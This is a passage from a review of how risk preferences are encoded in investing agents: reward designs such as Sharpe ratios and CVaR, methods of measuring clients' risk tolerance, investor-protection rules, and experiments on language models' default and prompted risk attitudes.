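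This follows from the ratio, which stays the same when a client moves part of a portfolio into cash. An agent can learn from this reward which mix of risky assets to hold, but how much cash it holds will depend on incidental factors such as trading costs or where training started, unless the designer adds a separate rule, such as a volatility target.

Newer versions fix other problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) also tests a variant that counts only downside movements as risk. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) points out that the differential ratio only approximates the true one, and calculates the exact ratio from running statistics. In *WaveCorr* (2021), Marzban, Delage and colleagues train directly on the ratio of a whole run, but concede that it is unsuited to describing downside risk. Even an exact ratio does not determine how much to hold in cash.

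Some rewards named after the Sharpe ratio don't penalise risk at all. In *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning*, Hêche, Barakat and colleagues (2025) set the reward to the agent's position times the price change, divided by recent volatility. Doubling the position doubles this reward whatever the risk, so it is unsurprising that their ordinary reinforcement learning agents were generally no more cautious than a forecasting model that ignored volatility in training. They concluded that dividing by volatility had improved profits by putting price changes on a common scale.

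### Raising the ratio by selling insurance

In 2007, William Goetzmann and colleagues showed that investors can raise their Sharpe ratios by selling options, without any forecasting skill. The best strategy of this kind gives up some large gains and accepts rare, severe losses.

Suppose an agent holds stocks and cash earns nothing. It also sells insurance that pays out only in a crash, which happens in 5% of years. Each dollar of cover sells for 14 cents, and the agent sells cover worth 20% of the account.

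| | Stocks only | Stocks and sold insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Good year (65%) | +20% | +22.8% |
| Poor year (30%) | −10% | −7.2% |
| Crash (5%) | −40% | −57.2% |
| Average return | 8% | 9.8% |
| Volatility | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| Sharpe ratio, all years | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Sharpe ratio, years without a crash | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The true ratio rises slightly even though the loss in a crash grows from 40% to 57%. The measured ratio can rise much more, because a five-year test has a 77% chance of containing no crash. In data without a crash, selling insurance appears to earn money without risk, so training would push the agent to sell as much as its limits allow.

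Goetzmann and colleagues proposed a replacement score that investors can't raise this way. It is essentially the certainty equivalent of power utility, so the designer still has to choose a gamma.

### Learning from the worst cases

CVaR addresses rare losses directly. In 2015 Aviv Tamar and colleagues published a method for training on it. The program runs the current policy many times, finds the return v that separates the worst share α of runs from the rest, and estimates the direction of improvement as

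the average of (R − v) × ∇ log P over the worst runs,

where P is the probability of the agent's choices in that run and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Since R is below v in all of these runs, each step makes the choices behind them less likely, and the correction is largest for the worst results.

With 1,000 runs and an α of 5%, an agent trained on CVaR learns only from the worst 50 runs. According to *Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026), CVaR needs 1/α times as many samples as an ordinary average, which is 20 times as many at the 5% level and 100 times as many at the 1% level. A pure CVaR objective also doesn't reward the agent for doing better in good markets.

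Distributional reinforcement learning uses more of the data. The agent estimates the whole range of possible future rewards and their probabilities, not only the average. It can then calculate CVaR or another risk measure from this estimate.

*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) used this approach to maximise ω × average return + (1 − ω) × CVaR, with CVaR covering the worst fifth of cases. The algorithm alternates between using the estimated distribution to set a weight for each possible total return and improving the policy under those weights. The agent divided money among US stocks, gold and cash in 63-day runs, with a trading cost of 0.25%. The data covered 2005 to 2024, and the last fifth was reserved for testing. In the next table, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the average result of an agent trained without regard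 to risk. The ± figures are standard deviations across training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the program's random choices.

| ω | Average score | Score in the worst fifth | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99 ± 1 | 1 ± 2 | 24.2% ± 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 98 ± 2 | 4 ± 5 | 23.9% ± 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 96 ± 6 | 6 ± 9 | 23.4% ± 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 94 ± 6 | 12 ± 16 | 21.2% ± 4.6 |
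| 0.2 | 85 ± 9 | 31 ± 16 | 15.3% ± 4.7 |
| 0 | 87 ± 17 | 33 ± 41 | 24.5% ± 0.2 |

As ω falls from 1.0 to 0.2, average returns fall, bad quarters improve and the drawdown shrinks by more than a third, as a client would expect. This is some of the better evidence that a risk setting can carry over to later data. But the results also become less predictable as ω falls, and a client who chooses 0.4 could easily receive an agent that behaves like one trained at 0.8. At an ω of 0, the drawdown is as large as with no concern for risk, but this figure deserves little weight because its tiny spread is hard to reconcile with the wide spreads in the other columns.

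One likely reason for the instability is that the training data contain too few bad quarters. The data cover 16 years, or 64 separate quarters, so the worst fifth is only about 13 quarters. A CVaR objective at the 5% level would have about three to learn from. Starting runs on random dates increases the number of runs, but they all draw on the same crises.

Hêche and colleagues compared three distributional methods on Dutch natural gas futures. C51 estimates the probabilities of 51 fixed results, QR-DQN estimates the results at fixed probabilities, and IQN can estimate the result at any probability. The agents could hold up to 10 contracts in either direction. The researchers counted how often an agent held at least 7 contracts in a volatile market, relative to an agent that always held 10. The table shows the average over four 90-day test periods.

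| CVaR level | C51 | QR-DQN | IQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average reward) | 43% | 50% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 36% | 57% | 58% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 67% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 67% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 60% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 64% | 21% |

A lower CVaR level should make an agent more cautious. It mostly did for C51 and IQN, but QR-DQN took more risk at every CVaR setting than in its ordinary version. The averages for C51 and IQN also hide large swings between test periods. At a level of 0.1, IQN scored 86% in the first period and 0% in the other three, when its profit was exactly zero and it apparently held nothing. A client who asked for steady caution would have been exposed to heavy risk in the first period and left uninvested in the rest.

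These agents reapply CVaR to the remaining rewards at each step instead of applying it to the result of the whole run. Moghimi and Ku compared the two approaches in a simulated trading problem and found that applying the risk measure at each step made agents more conservative and lowered their average returns at the more cautious settings.

### One agent with an adjustable setting

Training a new agent for every client takes a lot of computation. Murray, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hedging*, instead made risk aversion an input to the network. Their agent hedges options by making offsetting trades that reduce the risk of a bank's existing positions. Each training run starts with a randomly drawn risk aversion λ, which the network receives along with the market state. The draws are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the agent trains as often on values from 0.1 to 1 as on values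 from 1 to 10. One part of the network learns to trade, and another learns the certainty equivalent of the future cash flows for each λ.

The objective is exponential utility, which avoids the problems that Godbout and Durand found when an agent tracks a changing CVaR level. Murray and colleagues keep the risk setting λ fixed during each run, because a setting that changed with the market would make the agent's plans inconsistent over time. A client could still adjust λ if their circumstances changed, but the agent wouldn't have planned for this.

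Cherrat and colleagues' program first learns the distribution of profits and losses without a risk preference, then applies one by giving more weight to the bad results. In their tests, the program could use a single learned distribution to plan for preferences that the user chose afterwards. It still has to search for new trades for each preference, because the distribution describes the results of a particular trading policy and a more cautious client needs a different policy.

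Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model on a range of CVaR levels and lets the user pick a level when asking a question. The risk here is a low-reward response, so a cautious setting would produce a cautious portfolio only if the reward measured investment losses.

Other systems start from a description of the client. *LLM-based Personalized Portfolio Recommender* (2025) gives its agent a list of numbers that represent the client's risk preference, and adds a reward for portfolios that match it. *Selective Ensemble Based on Preference-Directed Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) translates named profiles into weights on performance measures. "Aggressive growth" puts about 0.63 on growth in wealth and 0.37 on alpha, the return that market exposure doesn't explain. "Low volatility" puts 0.72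 on drawdown and 0.28 on the Sortino ratio, a version of the Sharpe ratio that counts only downside risk, but no weight directly on volatility.

A risk setting can also adjust automatically. According to *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026), some robots use a more cautious CVaR level when they are close to an obstacle. An investing agent could likewise use a more cautious level in turbulent markets, but that number would again combine the client's preference with a forecast.

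### Why settings fail in practice

A penalty that is too large can stop an agent from investing. When Zhang and colleagues penalized trading, a coefficient of 0.001 gave the highest final wealth in all four markets. The agents started in cash, and at 0.1 they almost stopped trading and stayed in cash, ending within about 1% of their starting wealth in three of the markets.

The scale of the reward can have the same effect. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) multiplies each day's gain by 0.0001 and subtracts 0.1 times the square of the current drawdown. A 1% gain therefore adds 0.000001 to the reward, while each day spent 1% below the peak subtracts 0.00001. An agent that maximised this reward exactly would hold almost all cash when at a new high. Below its peak, it would have a reason to take risk, because the daily penalty ends only when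 it recovers the loss. Considering one day at a time, the best share in stocks is roughly the drawdown times the Kelly share, or 31% after a 20% loss in the stock example. The reward in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling* avoids this incentive by penalising only increases in drawdown.

The length of a time step matters too. Suppose the reward is the average return above cash minus 0.2 times volatility. With yearly figures from the stock example, stocks score 5% − 3.6% = 1.4%, so the agent buys as much as it can. With daily figures, the average return above cash is 0.02% and volatility is 1.13%, so stocks score −0.21% and the agent holds only cash. The results differ because average returns grow in proportion to time, while volatility grows with the square root of time. A variance penalty doesn't have this problem when returns are independent, because variance also grows in proportion to time.

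The terms in a reward can work against each other. *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) penalises downside risk but also rewards the portfolio's return minus a benchmark's return, divided by the portfolio's sensitivity to the market. When the benchmark returns more than cash, this second term penalises holding the cash that a cautious client would want. For example, if the benchmark returns 7% and cash 2%, a portfolio entirely in the benchmark scores 0 on this term, one with half in cash scores −5%, and one with three-quarters in cash scores −15%.

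Random seeds also make reward designs hard to compare. *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested three objectives with the same data and learning algorithm. Plain returns gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.22, a variance penalty at each step gave 1.43, and recursive utility, which uses the certainty equivalent of future value, gave 2.07. The largest drawdown was 12.3% with plain returns and 10.4% with recursive utility, but volatility was similar for all three. Since the researchers ran only one trial per data split, the differences could be partly due to the random seed.

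Designers can avoid some of these problems by starting with the client's target volatility or drawdown and searching for the coefficient that produces it in the intended market. They can then repeat the training with several seeds. They would need to recalibrate the coefficient if the market or the trading frequency changed.

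## Surveys and arguments: whose risk tolerance, and how to find it

Most of the objectives described so far contain a number that has to come from the client, such as a gamma, a loss limit or a CVaR level. Few clients could name theirs, but an adviser can estimate it by asking them to describe themselves, offering them gambles, or studying the portfolios they have already chosen. These methods often give different results for the same person, so a designer must also decide how closely an agent should follow the result.

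### Questionnaires

Questionnaires are the usual way to find a client's risk tolerance. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) cites an industry overview of more than 200 robo-advisers, services that manage portfolios automatically. Most of them profiled clients online and chose portfolios by mean-variance scoring. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes the questions used by Wealthfront, an early US robo-adviser. Wealthfront asked clients how they would react to a large market fall, and whether they cared more about gains, losses or both equally. It combined the answers with facts such as years to retirement into a score from 0.5 to 10.

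The firm still has to match scores to portfolios, because a score of 6 does not mean a gamma of 6. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reproduces three model portfolios from the brokerage Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014. The last column below adds the gamma that would lead to the same share of stocks in the earlier example, where stocks earn 5% more than cash with a volatility of 18%. The calculation treats bonds as safe.

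| Profile | Stocks | Yearly return | Volatility | Largest loss | Matching gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | 8.1% | 9.1% | 14.0% | 5.1 |
| Moderate | 60% | 9.4% | 15.6% | 32.3% | 2.6 |
| Aggressive | 80% | 10.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 1.9 |

Moving from conservative to moderate doubles the share in stocks and more than doubles the largest loss. One answer could decide which portfolio a client near the boundary gets.

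### Choices between lotteries

Economists often prefer to measure risk tolerance by watching people choose. The best-known test, from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002), gives a person ten choices between a safe lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, each lottery has a 10% chance of paying its higher amount. That chance rises by 10 percentage points with each choice and reaches 100% in the last, where everyone should take the risky lottery. Someone who cares only about the average payoff switches to the risky lottery after four safe choices, and more cautious people switch later.

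| Safe choices before switching | Average payoff given up in the last safe row | Gamma, if utility depends only on the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| 5 | $0.18 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| 6 | $0.51 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| 7 | $0.85 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| 8 | $1.18 | 0.97 to 1.37 |

In Holt and Laury's experiment, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and Holt and Laury put the typical gamma at about 0.3 to 0.5. An agent that used a gamma in this range in the Merton formula would hold stocks worth three to five times the client's wealth.

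The figure is so low because the calculation leaves out everything the person owns apart from the payoff. If utility instead depends on total wealth, a client with $100,000 who takes the safe lottery in the fifth row must have a gamma of about 10,000 or more, for the reason Rabin identified. An agent using that gamma would buy at most $15 of stocks. We can use the test to rank people by caution, but not to set gamma for a retirement account.

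When Holt and Laury multiplied real payoffs by 20, 50 or 90, people became much more cautious, but multiplying hypothetical payoffs had no significant effect. A sign-up questionnaire involves no real money, so it may understate how cautious a client will be with a large sum.

Nearly everyone in this design had made low-stakes choices before the high-stakes ones, so practice or fatigue could have explained part of the change. Holt and Laury addressed this flaw in a 2005 follow-up with the same main title. *Measuring Risk Aversion Model Independently* confirms that higher stakes make people more cautious in this test, and its results hold after accounting for order effects.

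### Reading preferences from a portfolio

A client's existing portfolio involves real money and the kind of decision the agent will make. To infer gamma from it, the adviser uses the Merton formula to find the gamma for which this portfolio would be the best one. The answer depends on what the client expected from the market. In the stock example, a portfolio with 60% in stocks implies a gamma of 2.6. In the medium-volatility market that Alsabah and colleagues simulated, where stocks earn about 8% a year more than cash with a volatility of 14%, the same portfolio implies a gamma of 7.

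Expectations also change faster than attitudes. *Risk Tolerance and Circumstances* (Weber and Klement, 2018) describes a quarterly survey of a UK online broker's clients from September 2008 to June 2009. Clients divided a hypothetical £100,000 between UK stocks and a safe asset that paid 4%. They rated the riskiness of the market and their agreement with statements such as "I am a financial risk taker."

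The average share in stocks fell from 56% to 46.5% by March 2009, but agreement with the statements hardly changed. The share fell mainly because the market felt riskier. An adviser who kept the forecast fixed and inferred gamma from these choices would have concluded that clients had become 20% more risk-averse.

Researchers disagree about how often bad times change investors' perception of risk without changing their risk aversion. Capponi and colleagues cite several studies in which risk aversion itself rises in bad times. If only the client's perception has changed, an agent that makes its own forecasts can keep the old risk-aversion parameter, gamma, and rely on its own estimate of the risk. If the client has become more risk-averse, the agent should hold less in stocks.

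The same distinction between beliefs and preferences applies to differences between groups. Weber and Klement report a study of 560 American students in which men scored 3.49 out of 5 for willingness to take financial risks and women scored 2.18. The difference in attitude disappeared once the researchers accounted for how risky each person thought the decisions were. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention demographic averages as a possible starting point for an agent, but note the objection that this stereotypes people. An agent that assigned women a higher gamma would also mistake a difference in beliefs for one in preferences.

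Portfolios can also reflect inattention. A client may hold 90% in cash because they never got around to investing it. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that an adviser can read too much into such data, for example by assuming the client compared alternatives they never looked at. They suggest combining observation with direct questions about whether the client was satisfied.

### How far the methods agree

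In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave six behavioural tests to 1,507 people. Estimates of each person's risk aversion differed from test to test, and so did the ranking of people by risk aversion. Questionnaires have a similar problem. Alsabah and colleagues cite an experiment by Yook and Everett, who gave the same investors six standard questionnaires and found low correlations between the results.

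According to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, two tests of the same trait should correlate at 0.5 or higher. This is a lenient standard for assigning portfolios. If scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.5, a client whom one test places in the most cautious third has only a 55% chance of scoring in that third on the other test, and a 14% chance of scoring in the boldest third.

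*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 people. In these data, people's reports of their general willingness to take risks, and of how often they took particular risks, were almost as stable over time as major personality traits and considerably more stable than their choices in behavioural tests.

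A stable answer can still be wrong, so it also matters whether self-descriptions predict behaviour. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite research by Dohmen and others, who asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10. In a related experiment, answers to this question predicted choices involving real money.

Combining many measures helps further. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* uses a general score drawn from 39 measures. When 109 people repeated the tests after six months, their first and second scores correlated at 0.85. At that correlation, about three-quarters of the people in the most cautious third would be in that third again. The analysis also separated financial risk-taking from choices between lotteries, which is another reason not to use a lottery test to set an investing agent's risk tolerance.

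### Advisers that keep learning

A client's answer about risk tolerance at sign-up becomes outdated, so several researchers have designed robo-advisers that update their estimates of it. *A Robo-Advisor System* (2024) models a client's expected utility from choices between pairs of options, and *PreFER* (2026) presents an interactive adviser with a scoring mechanism.

In Alsabah and colleagues' model, the adviser decides each month whether to invest using its own estimate of the client's risk aversion or ask the client to choose a portfolio. Asking costs the client 0.08% of the account, roughly the value of an hour's time for someone with $37,500 invested. The market has three states, and the client's risk aversion can differ between them. The adviser asks five times in each state, converts each chosen portfolio into a risk aversion coefficient, and averages the results. After that, it invests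 without asking.

The simulated clients' mistakes were large enough that their choices could reflect a coefficient up to 3 points away from the true one, on a scale from 2.2 to 8.3. Even so, within two years the adviser did almost as well as one that had known the client's preferences from the start. It also did better than clients who chose for themselves every month, even when choosing cost them nothing, because it averaged out many of their mistakes.

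Five answers leave a typical error of about 0.8 in the coefficient. One of the paper's formulas guarantees the exact coefficient in a given state, with 95% confidence, only after about 25,000 answers. Such precision is unnecessary because a slightly wrong portfolio is almost as good as the best one. The client loses about 3% of the benefit of holding stocks if the estimated coefficient is 20% too high, and about 6% if it is 20% too low.

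These results assume that clients' mistakes cancel out. A client who panics in every crash makes the same mistake each time, so averaging their answers from crashes would record the panic as their true preference for how to invest in one.

Capponi and colleagues model this problem directly. In their version, recent returns distort the gamma that a client reports:

reported gamma = true gamma × e^(−βs),

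where s is the average monthly return since the last meeting minus the expected return, and β measures how strongly the client reacts. Suppose that β is 4, the true gamma is 5, and the market does 10 percentage points worse than expected in one month. A client who meets the adviser every month then reports a gamma of 7.5, and the share in stocks falls from 31% to 21%. If the other eleven months are normal, a client who meets the adviser once a year reports 5.2.

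Waiting can introduce error, because the client's circumstances may change in the meantime. The table below uses Capponi and colleagues' approximate formula for the average error in the estimate of the client's risk tolerance, which is also roughly the error in the stock holding. As in their examples, the market has a volatility of 20% a year, and each month there is a 5% chance of an event that substantially changes the client's true gamma.

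| β | Rise in reported gamma after the bad month | Error, monthly meetings | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | Yearly | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 9% | 8% | 11% | 16% | 3 months |
| 4 | 49% | 18% | 12% | 14% | 18% | 4 months |
| 8 | 123% | 37% | 21% | 20% | 22% | 7 months |

Clients who react strongly to markets should therefore answer less often, and clients whose lives change often should answer more often. Wealthfront's policy followed similar reasoning. It allowed clients to change their risk score once a month and encouraged those who tried to change it more than three times in a year to find another manager.

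A fixed schedule is probably not the best solution, though. Clients can accurately report facts such as a job loss or a house purchase in any market, so an agent could ask about these often. It could ask about attitudes rarely, and preferably in calm markets, which is also when Weber and Klement advise agreeing on an investment policy.

Capponi and colleagues also consider an adviser that resists the client's wish to sell in recessions, when stocks in their model offer a better return for their risk. This raises the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, but the ratio doesn't measure whether the client can bear the loss. They concede that recessions are hard to identify as they happen, and suggest keeping the same portfolio weights throughout the business cycle as a compromise.

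### What investor-protection law requires

US and EU law treat willingness to take risk as one fact among several. Under Regulation Best Interest, which has applied in the US since 2020, a broker who recommends an investment to a retail customer must consider the customer's investment profile and have a reasonable basis for believing that the investment is in the customer's best interest. The rule defines that profile to include risk tolerance, age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon and need for cash.

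The regulation covers recommendations, so it may not apply to a tool that only carries out a client's own instructions. Separately, US robo-advisers that manage portfolios are fiduciaries under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and must act in the client's best interest, as Capponi and colleagues note.

The EU directive MiFID II requires firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios to assess whether an investment is suitable for the client. They must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance). Under the directive's detailed rules, a firm that uses an automated system remains fully responsible for the assessment.

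Weber and Klement report that in 2017 the EU's markets regulator proposed guidance that questionnaires should be "fit for purpose". They point out that the European rules required firms to update a client's profile when the client's finances changed, but did not mention changes in the client's emotional state. Dutch pension funds and insurers must measure participants' risk attitudes at least every five years, according to *A comparison of risk preference elicitation methods and presentation formats*. That study compared a game with a traditional questionnaire and found that the format mattered less than the elicitation method and the participants' characteristics.

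The instruction "invest aggressively" therefore gives the agent only a small part of what a human adviser would have to find out. For Christy, the investor who must make a single large purchase in ten years, the agent also needs the date and the price. Even with those details in the profile, a language model may not use all of it.

### Copying the client or offering a menu

Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two kinds of agent. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk as closely as possible. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets the attitude to risk and users choose from a menu, much as employees choose a fund for their retirement plan.

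Whether an agent should act as a proxy for its client depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a cautious client's adviser secretly stakes the client's retirement savings on a bet that could lose everything. The bet wins, and the client ends up slightly richer than with a safe investment. If caution is only a means of getting money, the client has lost nothing, and an agent may use a different strategy from the client's if it serves the client better. If the client also objects to the gamble itself, the adviser has deprived them of something they value, which favours a proxy.

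Measurement problems are a more practical argument for a menu. If two tests disagree about a client, an agent finely tuned to match one of them will partly reproduce that test's errors. Clatterbuck and colleagues instead suggest asking users one question, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and sorting them into five classes, from extremely cautious to extremely risk-seeking. The agent can then adjust to a user's financial choices without assuming that the user wants the same level of risk when booking flights.

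This seems the better default for investing because broad self-descriptions perform well. It still depends on how the developer translates a class into a portfolio, and Clatterbuck and colleagues have not tested whether users do better under their proposal.

A menu also makes it easier for developers to meet their duties. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that anyone who makes risky decisions for others owes them a duty of care. A developer is negligent if they never find out how an agent behaves under each setting, and reckless if they know a setting is dangerous and take too few precautions. Developers should therefore test each setting and publish the results, as US retirement plans must publish their funds' results over one, five and ten years. A fixed profile can build up such a record, but an agent tailored to one person has only that person's history.

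Asking users to approve trades doesn't remove these duties, because a client who has a few seconds to approve a complicated trade hasn't really accepted its risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a similar problem with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its human supervisor got a warning 0.2 seconds before the impact but was the only party to face criminal charges.

### Should there be limits?

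The case for letting clients choose any setting is that the money is theirs, they bear the losses, and reasonable people differ widely in how much risk they want. A developer that removes the riskiest settings may be protecting its own reputation more than the client. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that developers' attitudes to risk influence these decisions, and say they can't give a general test for when a setting becomes reckless.

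They argue for limits with the example of an agent that puts all of a client's money into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies. A human adviser can't stop a client from investing this way but doesn't have to help, and a developer can similarly refuse to offer the setting. The client loses a service but can still buy the assets directly. This argument is weaker if agents become the normal way to invest, because a setting that no developer offers would then be hard to obtain.

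A limit set at the Kelly share, above which typical growth falls, is less arbitrary than one based on a developer's taste, because a request to exceed it is more likely to be a mistake than a considered preference. A developer could show clients who make such a request their chance of losing half their money, then require them to confirm it. However, the limit is only as reliable as the forecast used to calculate it, and it doesn't protect a bold client who can't afford the losses.

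An agent may not know the client's attitude to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues for assuming the most cautious attitude within reason in such cases. In her example, a driver whose seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to set off without fixing them, but not to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that missing a gain can harm a client as much as suffering a loss, and that treating losses as worse than missed gains already assumes a good deal of risk aversion.

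Buchak's conclusion has some support even when missed gains count in full. Suppose a client's true gamma is 4, which in the stock example means holding 39% in stocks. If the agent assumes a gamma of 8, it holds 19%, and the client still gets three-quarters of the benefit of investing in stocks, measured by their own certainty equivalent. If it assumes a gamma of 2, it holds 77% and the client gets no benefit. Holding too much in stocks reduces the benefit as much as holding too little by the same number of percentage points, but halving gamma adds twice as many points as doubling it removes. Since different methods of measuring gamma can give estimates that differ by large multiples, a moderately cautious default is sensible, though an extremely cautious one would lose most of the benefit.

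Clatterbuck and colleagues also suggest that automation could make risk aversion less reasonable. Like Samuelson's colleague, many people would refuse a single favourable coin toss but accept 100 of them, and agents can make many more decisions than people. But investment decisions, unlike coin tosses, are rarely independent. An agent that trades the same stocks 100 times a day still loses money if the whole market falls, so a client has no reason to accept more risk just because the agent trades more often.

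### When many clients share a setting

A risk setting that suits each client can still cause problems when millions use it. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that a few companies and models will in effect make decisions that millions of people once made separately. They also suggest that large numbers of risk-seeking agents could drive up prices and pressure cautious people to take more risk than they want.

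Suppose one million clients each have $37,500 with the same agent, which aims for a volatility of 10%. In a calm market, it forecasts 10% volatility for stocks and invests everything in them. If the forecast then rises to 20%, the agent has to sell half of every client's stocks, or $18.75 billion in total. Selling on that scale could push prices down and volatility up, which would lead the agent to sell more. A test on a single account wouldn't reveal the problem, because one account is too small to move the market.

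Offering more risk profiles would not stop clients from selling at the same time if they all depend on the same forecast. When expected volatility doubles, cautious and bold clients all halve their holdings, and only the amounts they sell differ. Spreading the trades over several days or using different forecasting models would address the cause more directly, but some clients would carry more risk than they asked for until their trades were complete.

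## Experiments: how language models respond to a stated risk tolerance

A set of risk profiles is useful only if the agent behaves differently under each one. A language model is usually given its profile as a phrase in its instructions, such as "conservative investor". In the experiments below that assign a risk attitude, the newest models date from early 2026.

### What models do without a mandate

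A client who doesn't state a risk preference gets the model's default. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) measured this default with Charles Schwab's investor questionnaire. Two of its seven questions cover the time horizon. The other five, on topics such as investment knowledge and reaction to a loss, produce a risk score. They told GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B to suppose that they were individual investors. Each model completed the questionnaire 100 times, each time in a new conversation.

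GPT-4o had an average risk score of 24.7, which is moderately aggressive on Schwab's scale. Gemini scored 20.0 and Llama 19.7, both moderate. Gemini's answers were the same in all 100 runs, while GPT-4o's varied the most. Nearly all the answers described a long-term investor. Some of the questions have no true answer for a model, because it owns no stocks or bonds, so the scores describe the investor that each model's answers portray when it has no other information.

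Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested far more models (50, mostly from 2023 and 2024). They asked each one 100 times to label itself risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, and gave it several investment tasks. In one, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount. In another, it divided money between a stock index fund, with an average return of 9.08% and a volatility of 17.93%, and a Treasury bond with an average return of 4.25%. The last column below adds the gamma at which the Merton formula, treating the bond as safe, gives the same share in stocks as the model chose.

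| Model | Most frequent label | Average bet from $10 | Share in index fund | Matching gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-Lion 7B | Risk-loving (100%) | $6.00 | 90% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Risk-averse (100%) | $4.44 | 70% | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Risk-averse (100%) | $0.00 | 70% | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Risk-neutral (88%) | $9.56 | 69% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | Risk-neutral (99%) | $3.39 | 67% | 2.2 |
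| Claude 3 Opus | Risk-averse (95%) | $4.94 | 48% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, "MopeyMule" variant | Risk-averse (100%) | $0.66 | 19% | 7.8 |

Several well-known models put about 70% of the portfolio in stocks, somewhat more than Schwab's moderate portfolio does. A retired client who needs the money soon would get the same allocation unless the prompt mentioned those facts.

Ouyang and colleagues find a statistical relationship between the labels and the models' decisions across all 50 models, and conclude that the labels reliably predict those decisions. For individual models, however, the label predicts decisions poorly. GPT-4o chose "risk-neutral" almost every time, but a risk-neutral investor would bet the whole $10, because each dollar bet earns 15.5 cents on average. Gemma 2 9B refused the bet entirely but put 70% into stocks. The refusal may reflect a misreading of the bet rather than risk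 aversion. If the payout of two and a half times the stake includes the stake itself, the bet loses 17.5 cents per dollar on average, and anyone not seeking risk would refuse it.

A designer therefore learns little by asking a model how cautious it is. The answer can also change when a provider updates the model. The average share in the index fund was 56% for GPT-4, 63% for GPT-4 Turbo and 67% for GPT-4o.

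### Separating caution from pessimism

A model might hold few stocks because it dislikes risk or because it expects a turbulent market. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations. They tested six models from the second half of 2025, along with 100 people, on three tasks: flying a drone in wind, prioritising emergency patients, and investing.

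In the investing task, each model received 60 past price changes for each of three invented assets, with low, medium and high volatility. It rated the market's risk from 0 to 100, then divided its money among the assets. Sun and colleagues sorted the portfolios into five categories from cautious to aggressive and estimated which category each model would choose at every level of perceived risk. A model counts as bolder if it chooses riskier portfolios than another model that gives the market the same risk rating.

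The table shows the investing results. The third column shows how much a model's risk rating typically varied when given the same market repeatedly, as a percentage of its average rating. The fourth shows how often the model chose its most common portfolio category when its ratings were similar.

| Model | Rank, from most cautious | Variation in risk rating | Same portfolio category |
|---|---|---|---|
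| Grok 4 | 1 | 12.0% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 8.0% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 8.9% | 70% |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 1.5% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6.3% | 83% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost perfectly consistent. Gemini 3 Pro was the least consistent in its portfolios, although the earlier Gemini 1.5 Pro had given identical answers to Cho and colleagues' questionnaire. Consistency on multiple-choice questions evidently does not always carry over to a later model that chooses its own percentages.

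The models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in the investing and medical tasks. In the drone task, Grok 4 moved from most cautious to most aggressive, while the other five kept their order. Sun and colleagues read this as evidence that most models have a general risk attitude. That seems plausible for the five, but someone who had tested Grok 4 only on the drone task would have expected it to invest aggressively, when it was the most cautious investor of the six.

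The method also depends on the models using the 0-to-100 scale in the same way. Suppose two models hold identical portfolios in every market, but one rates each market 20 points more dangerous. That model will look bolder, because it holds the same portfolio at a higher danger rating. The ranking could therefore partly reflect differences in how the models use the scale.

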